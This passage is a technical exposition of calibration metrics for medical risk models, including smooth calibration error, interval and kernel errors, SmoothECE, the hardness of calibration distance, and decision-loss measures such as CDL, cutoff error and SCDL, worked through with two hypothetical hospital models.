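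The auditor earns 0.49 per unit staked on disease when model A predicts 0.51, and the same per unit staked against disease when it predicts 0.49. Each prediction covers half of the scans, so the average profit is 0.245 × (w(0.51) − w(0.49)). With unrestricted stakes of 1 and −1, this is 0.49, the exact ECE. If the stakes must vary slowly, they can differ by at most 0.02 between the two predictions, so smCE is 0.0049. For model B, the profit per unit is 0.51, so smCE is 0.0051.

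So smCE hardly distinguishes the model that gets every decision right at a cutoff of 0.5 from the one that gets every decision wrong. Critics object that a small distance from calibration permits very bad decisions, and defenders of smCE reply that users should add noise to the predictions before acting. smCE still works correctly as a measure of distance here, because both models are about 0.01 from a calibrated one.

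### Why it stays within a factor of 2

Błasiok and colleagues prove that smCE is always between half the lower distance and twice the lower distance.

The upper limit follows from the betting interpretation. Let v be the model's prediction for a patient and u the prediction after the smallest repair. Every betting plan has an average profit of zero against u. Replacing u with v changes the prediction error by |u − v|, which is multiplied by a stake of at most 1. It also changes the stake by at most |u − v|, which is multiplied by an error of at most 1. The profit on that patient therefore changes by at most 2|u − v|, so the average profit against v is at most twice the lower distance.

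The other direction is harder. Błasiok and colleagues wrote the lower distance as a linear program, an optimization problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, and extracted a betting plan from its dual. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter argument using the earth mover's distance. This is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into another, where work is the amount of probability moved times how far it moves. Each patient is a point (v, y), where v is the prediction and y is the outcome. Changing a prediction by 0.02 moves the point a distance of 0.02, and changing an outcome moves it a distance of 1.

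Suppose we keep all the predictions and replace each real outcome y with a simulated one, ỹ, drawn with the model's own probability v. The simulated data are perfectly calibrated. A standard theorem, Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, equates the work of getting from the real data to the simulated data with the largest gap in averages that any 1-Lipschitz function φ can show between them. Since ỹ is 1 with probability v, that gap is

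$$\mathbb{E}[\varphi(v,y)]-\mathbb{E}[\varphi(v,\tilde y)]=\mathbb{E}\big[(\varphi(v,1)-\varphi(v,0))\,(y-v)\big].$$

The factor φ(v,1) − φ(v,0) lies between −1 and 1 and changes at most twice as fast as v. Half of it is therefore a permitted betting plan, so the gap is at most 2 × smCE.

The lower distance allows changes to predictions but not to outcomes. Gopalan and colleagues prove that allowing changes to outcomes as well doesn't make the distance any smaller. The earth mover's distance to the nearest calibrated distribution equals the lower distance exactly, so the lower distance is at most 2 × smCE. Model A reaches this limit, since its lower distance of 0.0098 is exactly twice its smCE of 0.0049, so the factor of 2 in this bound can't be reduced.

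This result also gives smCE a meaning that doesn't involve betting. Up to a factor of 2, smCE is the amount of work needed to turn the test data into data that a calibrated model could have produced.

### Interval calibration and the upper distance

An approver cares more about the upper distance, which covers the worst population that fits the data. Błasiok and colleagues bound it with a modified form of binned ECE, the interval calibration error:

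$$\mathrm{intCE}(f)=\min_{\text{bins}}\big(\mathrm{ECE}_{\mathrm{bin}}(f)+\text{average bin width}\big).$$

Adding the width makes the total an upper bound on the upper distance. Replacing every prediction with the frequency of disease in its bin makes the predictions calibrated and moves each one by at most the bin's width plus its gap. This holds for any bins, so the choice of bins affects only the size of the bound.

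The interval error can't be far above the lower distance d either. To see why, lay down bins of equal width ε with a random shift, and let u again be the prediction after the cheapest repair. If u and v always fell in the same bin, the bin errors of the model would add up to at most the average of |u − v|, which is d. Patients for whom u and v fall in different bins contribute up to 2 each. A randomly placed boundary separates u from v with probability at most |u − v|/ε, so these patients add at most 2d/ε on average. Including the width, the total is at most

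$$d+\frac{2d}{\varepsilon}+\varepsilon .$$

Choosing $\varepsilon=\sqrt{2d}$ makes this $d+2\sqrt{2d}$, which is less than $4\sqrt d$ because d is never above 1. The whole chain is then

$$\text{lower distance}\;\le\;\mathrm{dCE}\;\le\;\text{upper distance}\;\le\;\mathrm{intCE}\;\le\;4\sqrt{\text{lower distance}}.$$

Both smCE and the interval error therefore achieve the best possible ratio, s/c = 2. In the worst case, smCE can be as small as a constant multiple of dCE², while the interval error can be as large as a constant multiple of √dCE.

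For models A and B, the best bin runs from 0.49 to 0.51. All the errors cancel inside it, so the interval error is its width, 0.02. Searching over every set of bins is awkward with real data, so Błasiok and colleagues propose a simpler version. It tries bin widths of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, averages the error over random shifts of the bins at each width, and reports the smallest total of error and width. It gives 0.20 for A and 0.21 for B, which are valid upper bounds but about ten times larger than the interval error.

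Interval error is also less stable than smCE. Błasiok and colleagues give an example with four equally common groups of patients, in which an arbitrarily small change in the predictions raises interval error from at most 1/48 to at least 1/24. The change merges two nearly equal predictions that a useful bin boundary had separated.

### Computing smCE

On a sample of n patients, smCE is the solution of a linear program. Each patient i has a prediction $v_i$, an outcome $y_i$ and an unknown stake $z_i$:

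$$\text{maximize}\quad\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-v_i)\,z_i\qquad\text{subject to}\quad -1\le z_i\le 1,\quad |z_i-z_j|\le|v_i-v_j|.$$

Sorting the patients by prediction means the last constraint is needed only for neighbours, so the number of constraints grows in proportion to n rather than n².

For the ten patients from the previous section, the program gives this plan:

| Prediction | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
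|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stake | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The average profit, 0.079, is the sample's smCE, and calculating it doesn't require choosing bins. A constant stake of 1 would earn 0.06, because half of the patients have the disease and the average prediction is 0.44. The other 0.019 comes from staking less around the healthy patient with a prediction of 0.65, as far as the limit on changes in the stake allows.

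General-purpose solvers become slow on large samples. *Testing Calibration in Nearly-Linear Time* (Lunjia Hu, Arun Jambulapati, Kevin Tian and Chutong Yang, 2024) gives a much faster exact method. It goes through the sorted patients, tracking the best profit for each possible stake, and its running time grows only slightly faster than n. The averaged two-bin error, a truthful metric, is also a fast approximation.

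In principle, smCE can be estimated from a sample. Błasiok and colleagues prove that estimating it to within ε takes a number of cases proportional to 1/ε², whatever the model. Unlike exact ECE, smCE is therefore testable in the sense used for approval rules.

### Kernel errors and SmoothECE

For everyday use, Błasiok and colleagues recommend the interval error or the *Laplace kernel calibration error*, which are simpler to program than smCE. The kernel error compares patients in pairs. If $r_i$ is patient i's outcome minus the prediction, the square of the kernel error is

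$$\mathrm{kCE}^2=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}r_i\,r_j\,e^{-|v_i-v_j|}.$$

Errors in the same direction at similar predictions raise the total, and errors in opposite directions lower it. The weight $e^{-|v_i-v_j|}$, called the Laplace kernel, shrinks as the predictions move apart. Aviral Kumar, Sunita Sarawagi and Ujjwal Jain proposed kernel errors in 2018 as a penalty for training neural networks. Błasiok and colleagues showed that the error with this kernel is a consistent measure. It is at least a third of smCE and at most a constant times the square root of the lower distance. These bounds give a ratio s/c of 4, which is a weaker guarantee than for smCE or the interval error.

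The sum has n² terms, but averaging 10n randomly chosen pairs estimates it to within roughly $1/\sqrt n$. This accuracy applies to the square of the kernel error, and an inaccuracy of 0.0025 in the square can change the estimated kernel error from 0 to 0.05, which is about the whole value for model A.

The choice of kernel matters because the Gaussian kernel, $e^{-(v_i-v_j)^2}$, is at least as common in machine learning as the Laplace kernel, but its error isn't a consistent measure. Like smCE, a kernel error is the largest profit from a family of betting plans, and the kernel determines the family. The Laplace kernel penalizes a plan for its size and slope, so it admits every plan that smCE allows, up to a factor of 3. The Gaussian kernel also penalizes curvature and every higher derivative, which nearly rules out plans that oscillate quickly.

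Błasiok and colleagues construct a model whose predictions alternate between too low and too high in waves of width ε. Its smCE is at least a constant times $\varepsilon^{5/2}$, while its Gaussian error is at most about $e^{-1/\varepsilon}$. Halving the width of the waves divides the first bound by less than 6 but squares the second, so the Gaussian error soon becomes too small to detect.

SmoothECE, or smECE, stays closer to ordinary ECE. Jarosław Błasiok and Preetum Nakkiran introduced it in *Smooth ECE* (2023), and despite the name it isn't the same metric as smCE. It replaces each patient's error with a bell curve centred on the prediction, adds up the curves, and measures the area between the total and zero:

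$$\mathrm{smECE}_\sigma(f)=\int_0^1\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[K_\sigma(t,f(X))\,(Y-f(X))\big]\Big|\,dt.$$

Here $K_\sigma$ is a Gaussian curve of width σ, reflected at 0 and 1 so that none of it falls outside the range of probabilities. With a very small σ, the metric is almost the same as exact ECE, including its jumps. With a large σ, errors at distant predictions cancel.

SmoothECE sets the bandwidth by a rule rather than leaving it to the user. Since a wider curve never increases the result, there is one width at which $\mathrm{smECE}_\sigma=\sigma$, and that value is the SmoothECE. A small SmoothECE therefore can't come from heavy smoothing, because the width equals the SmoothECE. Interval error prevents the same problem by adding the bin width. Błasiok and Nakkiran prove that SmoothECE is at least half the lower distance and at most twice its square root. The Gaussian curve causes no problem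 here because its width adjusts to the data, whereas the Gaussian kernel error above has a fixed width.

The metrics put very different numbers on the two hospital models:

| | Constant 0.5 | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower distance | 0 | 0.0098 | 0.0100 |
| Upper distance | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| smCE | 0 | 0.0049 | 0.0051 |
| Interval error | 0 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Laplace kernel error | 0 | 0.049 | 0.051 |
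| SmoothECE | 0 | 0.062 | 0.064 |

These metrics are all consistent calibration measures, except the two distances, which serve as bounds. All of the metrics, including the distances, give A and B nearly the same value. But SmoothECE is more than twelve times as large as smCE. If we divide the 0.01 in each model by 100, smCE falls by a factor of about 100, while SmoothECE and the kernel error fall by a factor of only about 10. A hospital therefore can't use an approval limit set for one of these metrics with another.

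### Exact dCE is out of reach

*Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (Qiao, 2026) shows that computing dCE directly is rarely practical, even for an approver with access to the patients' data as well as the predictions and outcomes.

Computing dCE exactly is easy in one case, when all patients in the population are equally common and each one's outcome is certain. An algorithm can then do it in time proportional to the fourth power of the number of patients. Patients with the same outcome are interchangeable, so the algorithm only has to consider groupings that keep the diseased patients, and separately the healthy ones, in order of prediction.

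Without either of those two conditions, the problem is NP-hard, which means that no algorithm solves every case quickly unless P = NP. The proof encodes the subset sum problem, which is to decide whether some of a given list of whole numbers add up to a given target, as a calibration problem. Qiao turns each number into a type of patient whose share of the population is proportional to it. The model's predictions are too high for these patients, and the smallest possible repair would lower the predictions for types whose shares add up to exactly the right amount. If no such selection of types exists, every repair is larger. A method for computing dCE could therefore also solve subset sum.

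For a fixed accuracy ε, Qiao's approximate algorithm runs in polynomial time, but the exponent grows in proportion to 1/ε, so the algorithm is far too slow for an accuracy of 0.01 in a large population.

dCE can also be hard to estimate from a sample. Suppose a quarter of patients get a prediction of 1/3, a quarter get 2/3, and the other half get 1/2. The patients at 1/3 and 2/3 all have a 50% chance of disease. In one version of the population, the patients at 1/2 all have a 50% chance too. The only way to calibrate the model is then to predict 1/2 for everyone, which changes predictions by 1/12 on average, so dCE is 1/12. In the other version, each patient at 1/2 is certain either to have the disease or not to have it. The model can then be calibrated with an average change of only 1/24, by lowering the prediction to 1/3 for some of the healthy patients at 1/2 and raising it to 2/3 for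 an equal number of the diseased ones. It is impossible to tell the two versions apart from a sample until the same patient appears twice, which takes a number of cases on the order of the square root of the population's size.

Qiao proves that, whatever the size of the population, a number of cases proportional to 1/ε³ is enough to ensure with high probability that the sample dCE is at most ε above the true dCE. No such guarantee exists for how far the sample dCE can fall below the true dCE. A sample dCE well above the approval limit is therefore good evidence against a model, but one below the limit may be an underestimate.

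Using the upper distance instead doesn't avoid the problem, even though it depends only on predictions and outcomes. Gopalan and colleagues show that estimating it more precisely than the quadratic relation allows requires a sample that grows at least with the square root of the number of distinct predictions. Suppose a model's predictions are all near 0.49 or 0.51 and differ only in their later digits. Those digits might identify exactly who has the disease, or they might be noise. In the first case, a remapping could use them to calibrate the model with only small changes to its predictions, but the two cases look the same in a sample where no prediction repeats.

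### What an approver can report

An approver can still bound dCE. It is at least half of smCE and, for any bins fixed in advance, at most binned ECE plus the average bin width. For model A, using a single bin from 0.49 to 0.51 for the upper bound, dCE is between about 0.0025 and 0.02. These are population figures, and the bounds in a real report would be wider to allow for sampling error.

An auditor can prove the lower bound by publishing the betting plan that attains smCE, which others can then test on new patients. Proving that a model is close to calibrated requires a nearby calibrated model. Replacing each prediction with the outcome frequency in its bin produces one.

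smCE alone gives a much weaker ceiling on dCE. The inequalities above imply only that dCE is at most $4\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{smCE}}$, so Model A's smCE of 0.0049 allows a dCE of up to 0.40. Guaranteeing a dCE below 0.05 this way would require an smCE below 0.00008, which no ordinary test set could establish.

Błasiok and colleagues' simulations give some idea of when this gap matters. They started with a perfectly calibrated model whose predictions were spread evenly from 0 to 1, then made it overconfident by pushing the predictions towards the ends, or underconfident by pushing them towards 0.5. With 10,000 cases per run, the metrics rose and fell together for overconfident models. For moderately underconfident ones, interval error and binned ECE were much higher than smCE and the kernel error. When the predictions were squeezed almost all the way to 0.5, the true distance and the consistent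 measures went to zero. Binned ECE with 20 bins did not, because of the same boundary at 0.5 that inflates it for model A. The data were synthetic and came from a single family, so the simulations show that the metrics can diverge, but not how often they do on real models.

Gopalan and Hu also note that smCE doesn't extend efficiently to models with many possible answers. For a tumour classifier with five grades, an approver would have to reduce the predictions to yes-or-no questions and report an smCE for each.

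## The case for metrics that bound the cost of bad decisions

Model B is only 0.01 away from a perfectly calibrated model, yet a clinician who treats whenever its prediction is above 0.5 makes the wrong decision for every patient. If a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, following B scores 0 per patient, while doing the opposite would score 1. That is the largest loss possible, and distance from calibration barely reflects it.

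### Swap regret and calibration decision loss

Swap regret measures this kind of loss. A decision task consists of a set of actions and a utility U(a, y), between 0 and 1, for taking action a when the outcome is y. Someone who trusts the model takes the action r(f(X)) that would have the highest expected utility if the prediction were the true probability. Their swap regret is

$$\mathrm{SR}=\max_{\sigma}\;\mathbb{E}\big[U(\sigma(r(f(X))),Y)-U(r(f(X)),Y)\big],$$

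where σ exchanges actions by a fixed rule, such as "discharge everyone I would have treated and treat everyone I would have discharged". At the 0.5 cutoff, that rule gives B a swap regret of 1. (The clinician's loss used earlier for the bound on exact ECE charges only 0.5 for a mistake at this cutoff, so the same failure appeared there as 0.5.)

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in the 1990s that a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if users who trust it have no swap regret in any decision task. Hu and Wu extend this to imperfect models with a metric called calibration decision loss (CDL), which is the largest swap regret over all decision tasks with utilities between 0 and 1. If a model's CDL is 0.03, no user loses more than 0.03 per decision by trusting its predictions.

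Searching through every possible task sounds hopeless, but tasks with a single cutoff are nearly enough. Take the clinician from the bound on exact ECE, who loses |q − τ| per patient when the cutoff τ lies between the prediction p and the true frequency q. Let L be the largest average cost at any cutoff. Hu and Wu's results imply that

$$L\;\le\;\mathrm{CDL}\;\le\;2L,$$

because any task, however many actions it has, behaves like a mixture of single-cutoff tasks whose weights add up to at most 2.

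For model B, L is 0.5 and CDL is 1. For model A, L is 0.245, at a cutoff just above 0.51, and CDL is 0.49. Exact ECE was 0.51 for B and 0.49 for A, so CDL is the first metric here on which B scores far higher than A.

A gets every decision right at the 0.5 cutoff, but its 0.49 is the utility a clinician can lose by trusting its predictions when there is a third option. Suppose the clinician can also order a second scan, which has a utility of slightly more than 0.51 whatever it finds. Treating a patient with a prediction of 0.51 has an expected utility of 0.51, and so does discharging one with a prediction of 0.49. A clinician who trusts A therefore orders a second scan for everybody and earns about 0.51, even though A's predictions contain enough information to earn 1.

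Swapping one action for another wouldn't recover that loss, because everyone gets the same action. But a task may include the same action twice under different labels, such as "scan after a 0.49" and "scan after a 0.51", and the clinician can then swap each separately. CDL covers all tasks, including ones like this, so it compares a model with the best remapping of its predictions.

Whether an approver should count this against A is debatable. No user does worse with A than with a constant 0.5, and users with cutoffs between 0.49 and 0.51 do much better. Rejecting A and using the base rate instead therefore helps nobody. The U-calibration error, which Kleinberg and colleagues introduced in 2023, compares, for every user, acting on the model with always taking the best single action. It is 0 for A and about 0.5 for B. Hu and Wu don't accept it as a measure of calibration because it can be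 zero for a miscalibrated model, as it is for A.

### How CDL relates to ECE

CDL is at least the square of exact ECE and at most twice exact ECE.

For the upper bound, suppose a group of patients has prediction p and true disease frequency q. Changing the probability of disease from q to p changes the expected utility of any action by at most |q − p|. The clinician takes an action that would be optimal if the probability were p. At the true frequency q, the expected utility of that action is therefore at most 2|q − p| below that of the best action. Averaging over patients gives the bound of 2 × ECE. Model B's CDL is 1, just below its bound of 1.02.

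The lower bound comes from a task in which the user states a number a and receives 1 − (a − Y)². A user who trusts the model states its prediction p. Under the best remapping, the user instead states the true frequency q, which raises the average payoff by the average of (q − p)². This gain is at least the square of the average gap between q and p.

The gap between the two bounds matters in practice. In an example from Hu and Wu, worked out here for 10,000 forecasts, they fall into 100 equal groups spread between 0 and 1, and the true frequency in each group is 0.1 away from its forecast. Exact ECE is 0.1. But any one cutoff leads to wrong decisions only in groups where it lies between the forecast and the true frequency. There are at most about 20 such groups, and the average loss in them is 0.05. L is therefore at most about 0.01, and CDL at most about 0.02. ECE is larger because it counts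 the errors in every group, though most of them can't affect any particular user.

### Why a full guarantee is untestable

Bairaktari and colleagues prove with one example that no metric can be both testable and fully actionable for people who take predictions at face value.

Suppose a model's predictions are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3 and are all exactly right. Users again state a number a and receive 1 − (a − Y)². An approver tests the model on T patients, each with a different prediction.

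If those T patients are the whole population, each prediction belongs to one person, whose outcome is fixed. A remapping can then replace every prediction with that person's outcome and earn the full 1. Taking the predictions at face value loses at least 1/9 per patient, and about 0.24 on average. A larger T doesn't help, because the predictions are still all different.

A metric that bounds swap regret in every population must bound it in this one, so its value on the sample is at least 1/9. A testable metric must approach zero as the sample from a perfectly calibrated model grows, so no metric can both be testable and bound swap regret in every population.

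This proof assumes that the approver applies the metric directly to the sample. An estimator that tried to subtract the part due to chance would also fail, because it could not tell apart the two hospitals from the argument about exact ECE. Swap regret is zero at the first and about 0.25 at the one with the register.

Both arguments depend on a remapping that uses the last digits of a prediction to look up one patient's outcome. No clinician could discover such a rule from data. We can exclude it by comparing users only with simpler remappings, or by having them blur the predictions before acting, which destroys those digits.

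### Cutoff calibration error

Rossellini and colleagues limit the remappings. Their cutoff calibration error is the largest net error over any interval of predictions:

$$\mathrm{Cutoff}(f)=\max_{I}\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-f(X))\,\mathbf 1\{f(X)\in I\}\big]\Big|.$$

The auditor from the smCE section would now stake 1 on every patient whose prediction falls in one interval and nothing on the rest. The stakes no longer have to vary slowly, but they can change only at the ends of that interval.

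For model A, an interval that contains only the prediction 0.51 gives 0.5 × 0.49 = 0.245. The same interval gives 0.255 for model B. An interval that contains both predictions gives zero, because the errors cancel. The constant prediction 0.5 has a cutoff error of zero, so the metric jumps when predictions change by only 0.01, and it isn't a consistent measure.

The cutoff error is easy to compute from a running total of outcome minus prediction, with patients sorted by prediction. It equals the highest total minus the lowest, divided by the number of patients. For the ten patients used earlier, the total falls to −0.30 after the third patient and rises to 0.80 after the sixth, so the cutoff error is 0.11. The three patients with predictions of 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35 account for all of it.

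A clinician with any cutoff τ who takes predictions at face value loses at most twice the cutoff error compared with using the best monotone remapping, meaning one that never falls or never rises as the prediction increases. A monotone remapping changes the decision on at most one interval of predictions below τ and one above it. If it switches an interval of patients below τ to treatment, their predictions are all lower than τ, so the gain, which is the average of Y − τ over that interval, is no larger than the average of Y − f(X), which the cutoff error bounds. The same argument covers patients above τ whom the remapping leaves untreated. Reversing B's predictions is a monotone remapping, and it gains 0.5 by this measure of loss, just under the bound of 0.51.

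The guarantee is stronger for yes-or-no decisions. Aaron Roth and Mirah Shi proved in 2024 that swap regret is at most a constant times the number of actions times the cutoff error. Each action corresponds to an interval of predictions, and the errors on that interval limit the gain from swapping the action for another. A clinic that only decides whether to treat can therefore gain little from any swap of its actions when the cutoff error is small. The guarantee weakens when there are many possible actions, such as doses.

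Cutoff error can be small even when individual predictions are far off, if the errors alternate in direction. Suppose 100 equally common predictions are alternately too low and too high by 0.2. Exact ECE is 0.2, but the cutoff error is only 0.002 because neighbouring errors cancel. A clinician with a cutoff of 0.5 loses about 0.02 compared with the best remapping of the predictions. To avoid that loss, they would have to treat patients in some narrow bands of predicted risk and skip those in the bands between. Rossellini and colleagues consider that standard unrealistic, since nobody carries an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%.

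Bairaktari and colleagues fairly object that any limit on remappings is arbitrary and assumes something about the model's errors that users can't easily check. But monotone remappings do account for systematic overconfidence, contrary to their suggestion. If a model predicts 0.1 and 0.9 equally often when the true frequencies are 0.3 and 0.7, the correction is an increasing function, and the cutoff error is 0.1.

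### The 500-case simulation

Rossellini and colleagues tested the metrics on artificial data. Each case had a number X between 0 and 1, and the probability of the event was

$$\alpha(1-2X)^2+(1-\alpha)X.$$

In each of 100 runs, they drew α at random, fitted a logistic regression to 500 cases, and measured how much a user with a cutoff of 0.35 lost by trusting the model's predictions. When α is near 0, the event becomes more likely as X rises, and logistic regression fits well. When α is near 1, the probability is high at both ends of X's range and low in the middle, a shape that logistic regression can't produce.

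Low exact ECE and low cutoff error were associated with small losses. The relationship between dCE and the losses was noisy and sometimes negligible, and some models with a small dCE still led to poor decisions.

The set-up makes this outcome likely. The average probability of the event is 1/3 when α is 1, so a badly fitting regression predicts close to 1/3 for everyone. Predicting exactly 1/3 for everyone would be calibrated, so these predictions have a low dCE. They are also close to the cutoff of 0.35, where small differences in prediction change decisions. The simulation confirms that the failure of model B can occur with an ordinary fitting method, but it doesn't show how often predictions fall this close to a cutoff in practice.

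Rossellini and colleagues also asked which corrections a developer could apply to a model that fails. Isotonic regression replaces the predictions with the best-fitting step function that never decreases. Its cutoff error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for any population, where n is the number of cases used for the correction. Platt scaling has no such guarantee, and they constructed a model with four possible predictions that it leaves miscalibrated even with unlimited data, because no logistic curve passes through the true frequencies.

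### Rounding before acting

Bairaktari and colleagues keep every remapping in the comparison but have users round each prediction to a grid and act on the rounded number as if it were the true probability. The soft-binned calibration decision loss (SCDL) is roughly the CDL of the rounded predictions.

The rounding is random. On a grid of quarters, a prediction of 0.30 becomes 0.25 with probability 0.8 and 0.50 with probability 0.2, so its average stays at 0.30. A small change in the prediction changes these probabilities only slightly, so there are no jumps at the grid points.

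On a grid with spacing 1/m, let $\pi_j$ be the share of patients whose prediction becomes j/m, and let $q_j$ be the frequency of disease among them. Then

$$\mathrm{SCDL}_m=\max_i\Big[\sum_{j\le i}\pi_j\big(q_j-\tfrac{i+1}{m}\big)_+ +\sum_{j>i}\pi_j\big(\tfrac{i}{m}-q_j\big)_+\Big],$$

where $(x)_+$ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Imagine a user whose cutoff lies between i/m and (i+1)/m. The first sum covers patients with rounded predictions below the cutoff and true frequencies above it, and the second covers the reverse. The formula ignores crossings that stay within the gap between the two grid points, because rounding can cause those even when the original model is perfectly calibrated.

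A coarse grid hides errors, but a fine one brings back the noise that makes CDL untestable. SCDL is therefore defined by taking the larger of $\mathrm{SCDL}_m$ and the grid spacing 1/m for each m = 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, then using the smallest result. As the grid gets finer, $\mathrm{SCDL}_m$ rises and the spacing falls, so the minimum is where they roughly balance. Interval calibration error and SmoothECE use the same principle to set their widths.

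Here is the calculation for model B:

| Grid spacing | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on that grid | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.075 | 0.155 |
| Larger of loss and spacing | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.075 | 0.155 |

B's SCDL is therefore 0.075, and A's is 0.0625, also on the grid of sixteenths. The two scores are close, as they were under smCE, because SCDL is a consistent measure and both models are near the constant 0.5. B's score is low because SCDL is based on the assumption that nobody will act on B's predictions as stated.

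For users who do round to the matching grid, swap regret is at most four times SCDL in any task with utilities between 0 and 1. For B, that bound is 0.30. Rounding lowers B's actual swap regret at the 0.5 cutoff from 1 to 0.16, because 84% of patients now get a prediction of exactly 0.5, and no remapping of that prediction could help.

Rounding also makes SCDL much easier to estimate than CDL. With T test cases, each group on the grid holds about T/m of them, and chance moves its frequency by about $\sqrt{m/T}$. As in the example with 100 groups, a cutoff is affected only by groups near enough for chance to push their frequency across it. These are about $\sqrt{m/T}$ of the total, and multiplying that share by the error per group gives an overall error of about m/T. With m close to √T, both this error and the spacing 1/m are about 1/√T. Bairaktari and colleagues prove that no metric with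 an equally broad guarantee can improve on 1/√T, and SCDL matches it up to a logarithmic factor.

### SCDL against the cutoff error

The experiments in Bairaktari and colleagues reuse the artificial data above. These are the means and standard deviations of the estimates from 1,000 test cases:

| | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.8 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| smCE | 0.021 ± 0.014 | 0.028 ± 0.013 | 0.027 ± 0.016 | 0.025 ± 0.016 |
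| Cutoff error | 0.030 ± 0.012 | 0.068 ± 0.016 | 0.110 ± 0.016 | 0.136 ± 0.015 |
| Binned ECE, 10 bins | 0.043 ± 0.011 | 0.117 ± 0.015 | 0.140 ± 0.054 | 0.064 ± 0.065 |
| SCDL | 0.016 ± 0.003 | 0.036 ± 0.006 | 0.080 ± 0.014 | 0.076 ± 0.034 |

SCDL has the smallest standard deviation in three of the four columns, which Bairaktari and colleagues take as a sign that it is the easiest to estimate. But its values are also smaller than the cutoff error's. Relative to the mean, SCDL varies less than the cutoff error when α is 0 or 0.5 and more when α is 0.8 or 1. At α = 1, where the model fits worst, SCDL's standard deviation is 45% of its mean and the cutoff error's is 11%. This comparison is largely inconclusive, because an approver most needs a stable estimate when a model is bad.

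smCE barely changes as the model gets worse, for the reason given above: the predictions bunch up near a calibrated constant.

They then drew 200 random values of α and compared each metric with the loss of a user who has a cutoff of 0.35 and doesn't round. For the ordinary regression, every metric except smCE correlated strongly with the loss. For a reversed version that predicts 1 − f(X), ECE still correlated strongly with the loss and SCDL correlated moderately. The cutoff error no longer correlated strongly, but it was still an upper bound on the loss.

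Bairaktari and colleagues say this happens because the best remapping of the reversed model isn't monotone. But reversing the predictions only turns an increasing remapping into a decreasing one, and the guarantee for the cutoff error covers both. That fits the finding that the upper bound still held. An approver who relied on the cutoff error here would have been safe but might have rejected some reversed models that did less harm than others with the same score.

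### Noise before acting

Defenders of smCE have a similar answer to model B: add random noise to each prediction before acting on it. Gopalan and colleagues prove that if the noise is spread evenly between −σ and σ, the regret is at most a constant times

$$\sigma+\frac{\mathrm{smCE}}{\sigma}.$$

With noise, the probability that a clinician treats rises gradually as the prediction passes the cutoff, with a slope of about 1/σ, instead of jumping there. The regret then resembles the profit from one of the auditor's slowly varying betting plans, multiplied by 1/σ, which accounts for the second term. The first term is the regret from acting on predictions that the noise shifts by up to σ. Setting σ to √smCE balances the two terms, so the regret is on the order of √smCE.

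In their paper on smooth calibration, Hartline and colleagues had already proved a bound of the same order for ECE and CDL after adding noise to the predictions. They used a kind of noise from differential privacy, a technique for hiding individual records, because it makes the outputs for two nearby predictions hard to tell apart.

For B, √smCE is about 0.071. The next table gives the share of correct decisions at the 0.5 cutoff when users take the predictions as stated, round them at random to sixteenths, or add noise of up to 0.071:

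| | As stated | Rounded | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 58% | 57% |
| Model B | 0% | 42% | 43% |
| Constant 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Both methods protect users of B by making the predictions of both A and B nearly useless. A hospital that knew it had A would not accept this, though one that couldn't rule out B might. Even then, it would get almost the same result from a constant prediction.

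This doesn't count as a loss under the theorem, because the benchmark is the best remapping of the same noisy predictions. Gopalan and colleagues use a version of A and B to show that the benchmark has to be this weak. If it were the best remapping of the original predictions, B's regret would stay near 1/2 however small its smCE.

A better way of blurring the predictions can't avoid the square root either. Hartline and colleagues prove this, and Bairaktari and colleagues give a simpler argument with two populations. At one hospital, patients get predictions of 0.4 or 0.6 at random and all have a 50% chance of disease. At another, every patient gets 0.4 and has a 39% chance of disease. The smCE is 0.01 at both. A clinician with a cutoff of 0.45 should treat everybody at the first hospital and nobody at the second, but can't tell from a prediction of 0.4 which hospital the patient is in. Any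 policy, including a random one, loses at least 0.018 per patient at one of them. If the predictions are 0.49 and 0.51 instead, with the other numbers scaled to match, smCE falls by a factor of 100, but the unavoidable loss falls only by a factor of about 10.

Noise may be unnecessary for models whose errors change gradually. Hartline and colleagues point out that exact ECE is at most of the order of √dCE if the gap between true frequency and prediction never changes faster than the prediction does. A and B are far from meeting this condition, because the gap jumps by almost 1 between predictions of 0.49 and 0.51.

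### Estimation rates

Bairaktari and colleagues compare the metrics by how quickly the null reading shrinks, meaning the value that a perfectly calibrated model shows on average in a test of T cases:

| Metric | Whose swap regret it bounds | Null reading shrinks like | Effect of going from 1,000 to 100,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDL | Anyone who takes predictions at face value | It doesn't | None |
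| smCE | Nobody's | $T^{-1/2}$ | Divides it by 10 |
| √smCE | Users who add noise | $T^{-1/4}$ | Divides it by 3.2 |
| Cutoff error | Face-value users, against monotone remappings | $T^{-1/2}$ | Divides it by 10 |
| Binned ECE, about $T^{1/3}$ bins | Users who round | $T^{-1/3}$ | Divides it by 4.6 |
| SCDL | Users who round | $T^{-1/2}\log T$ or faster | Divides it by 6 or more |

For users who add noise, SmoothECE has the same rate as binned ECE. The cutoff error could cover all remappings only if it were raised to a power of 2/3 or less, which would slow its rate to $T^{-1/3}$ at best. ChatGPT Pro discovered this result and its proof, and Bairaktari and colleagues checked them.

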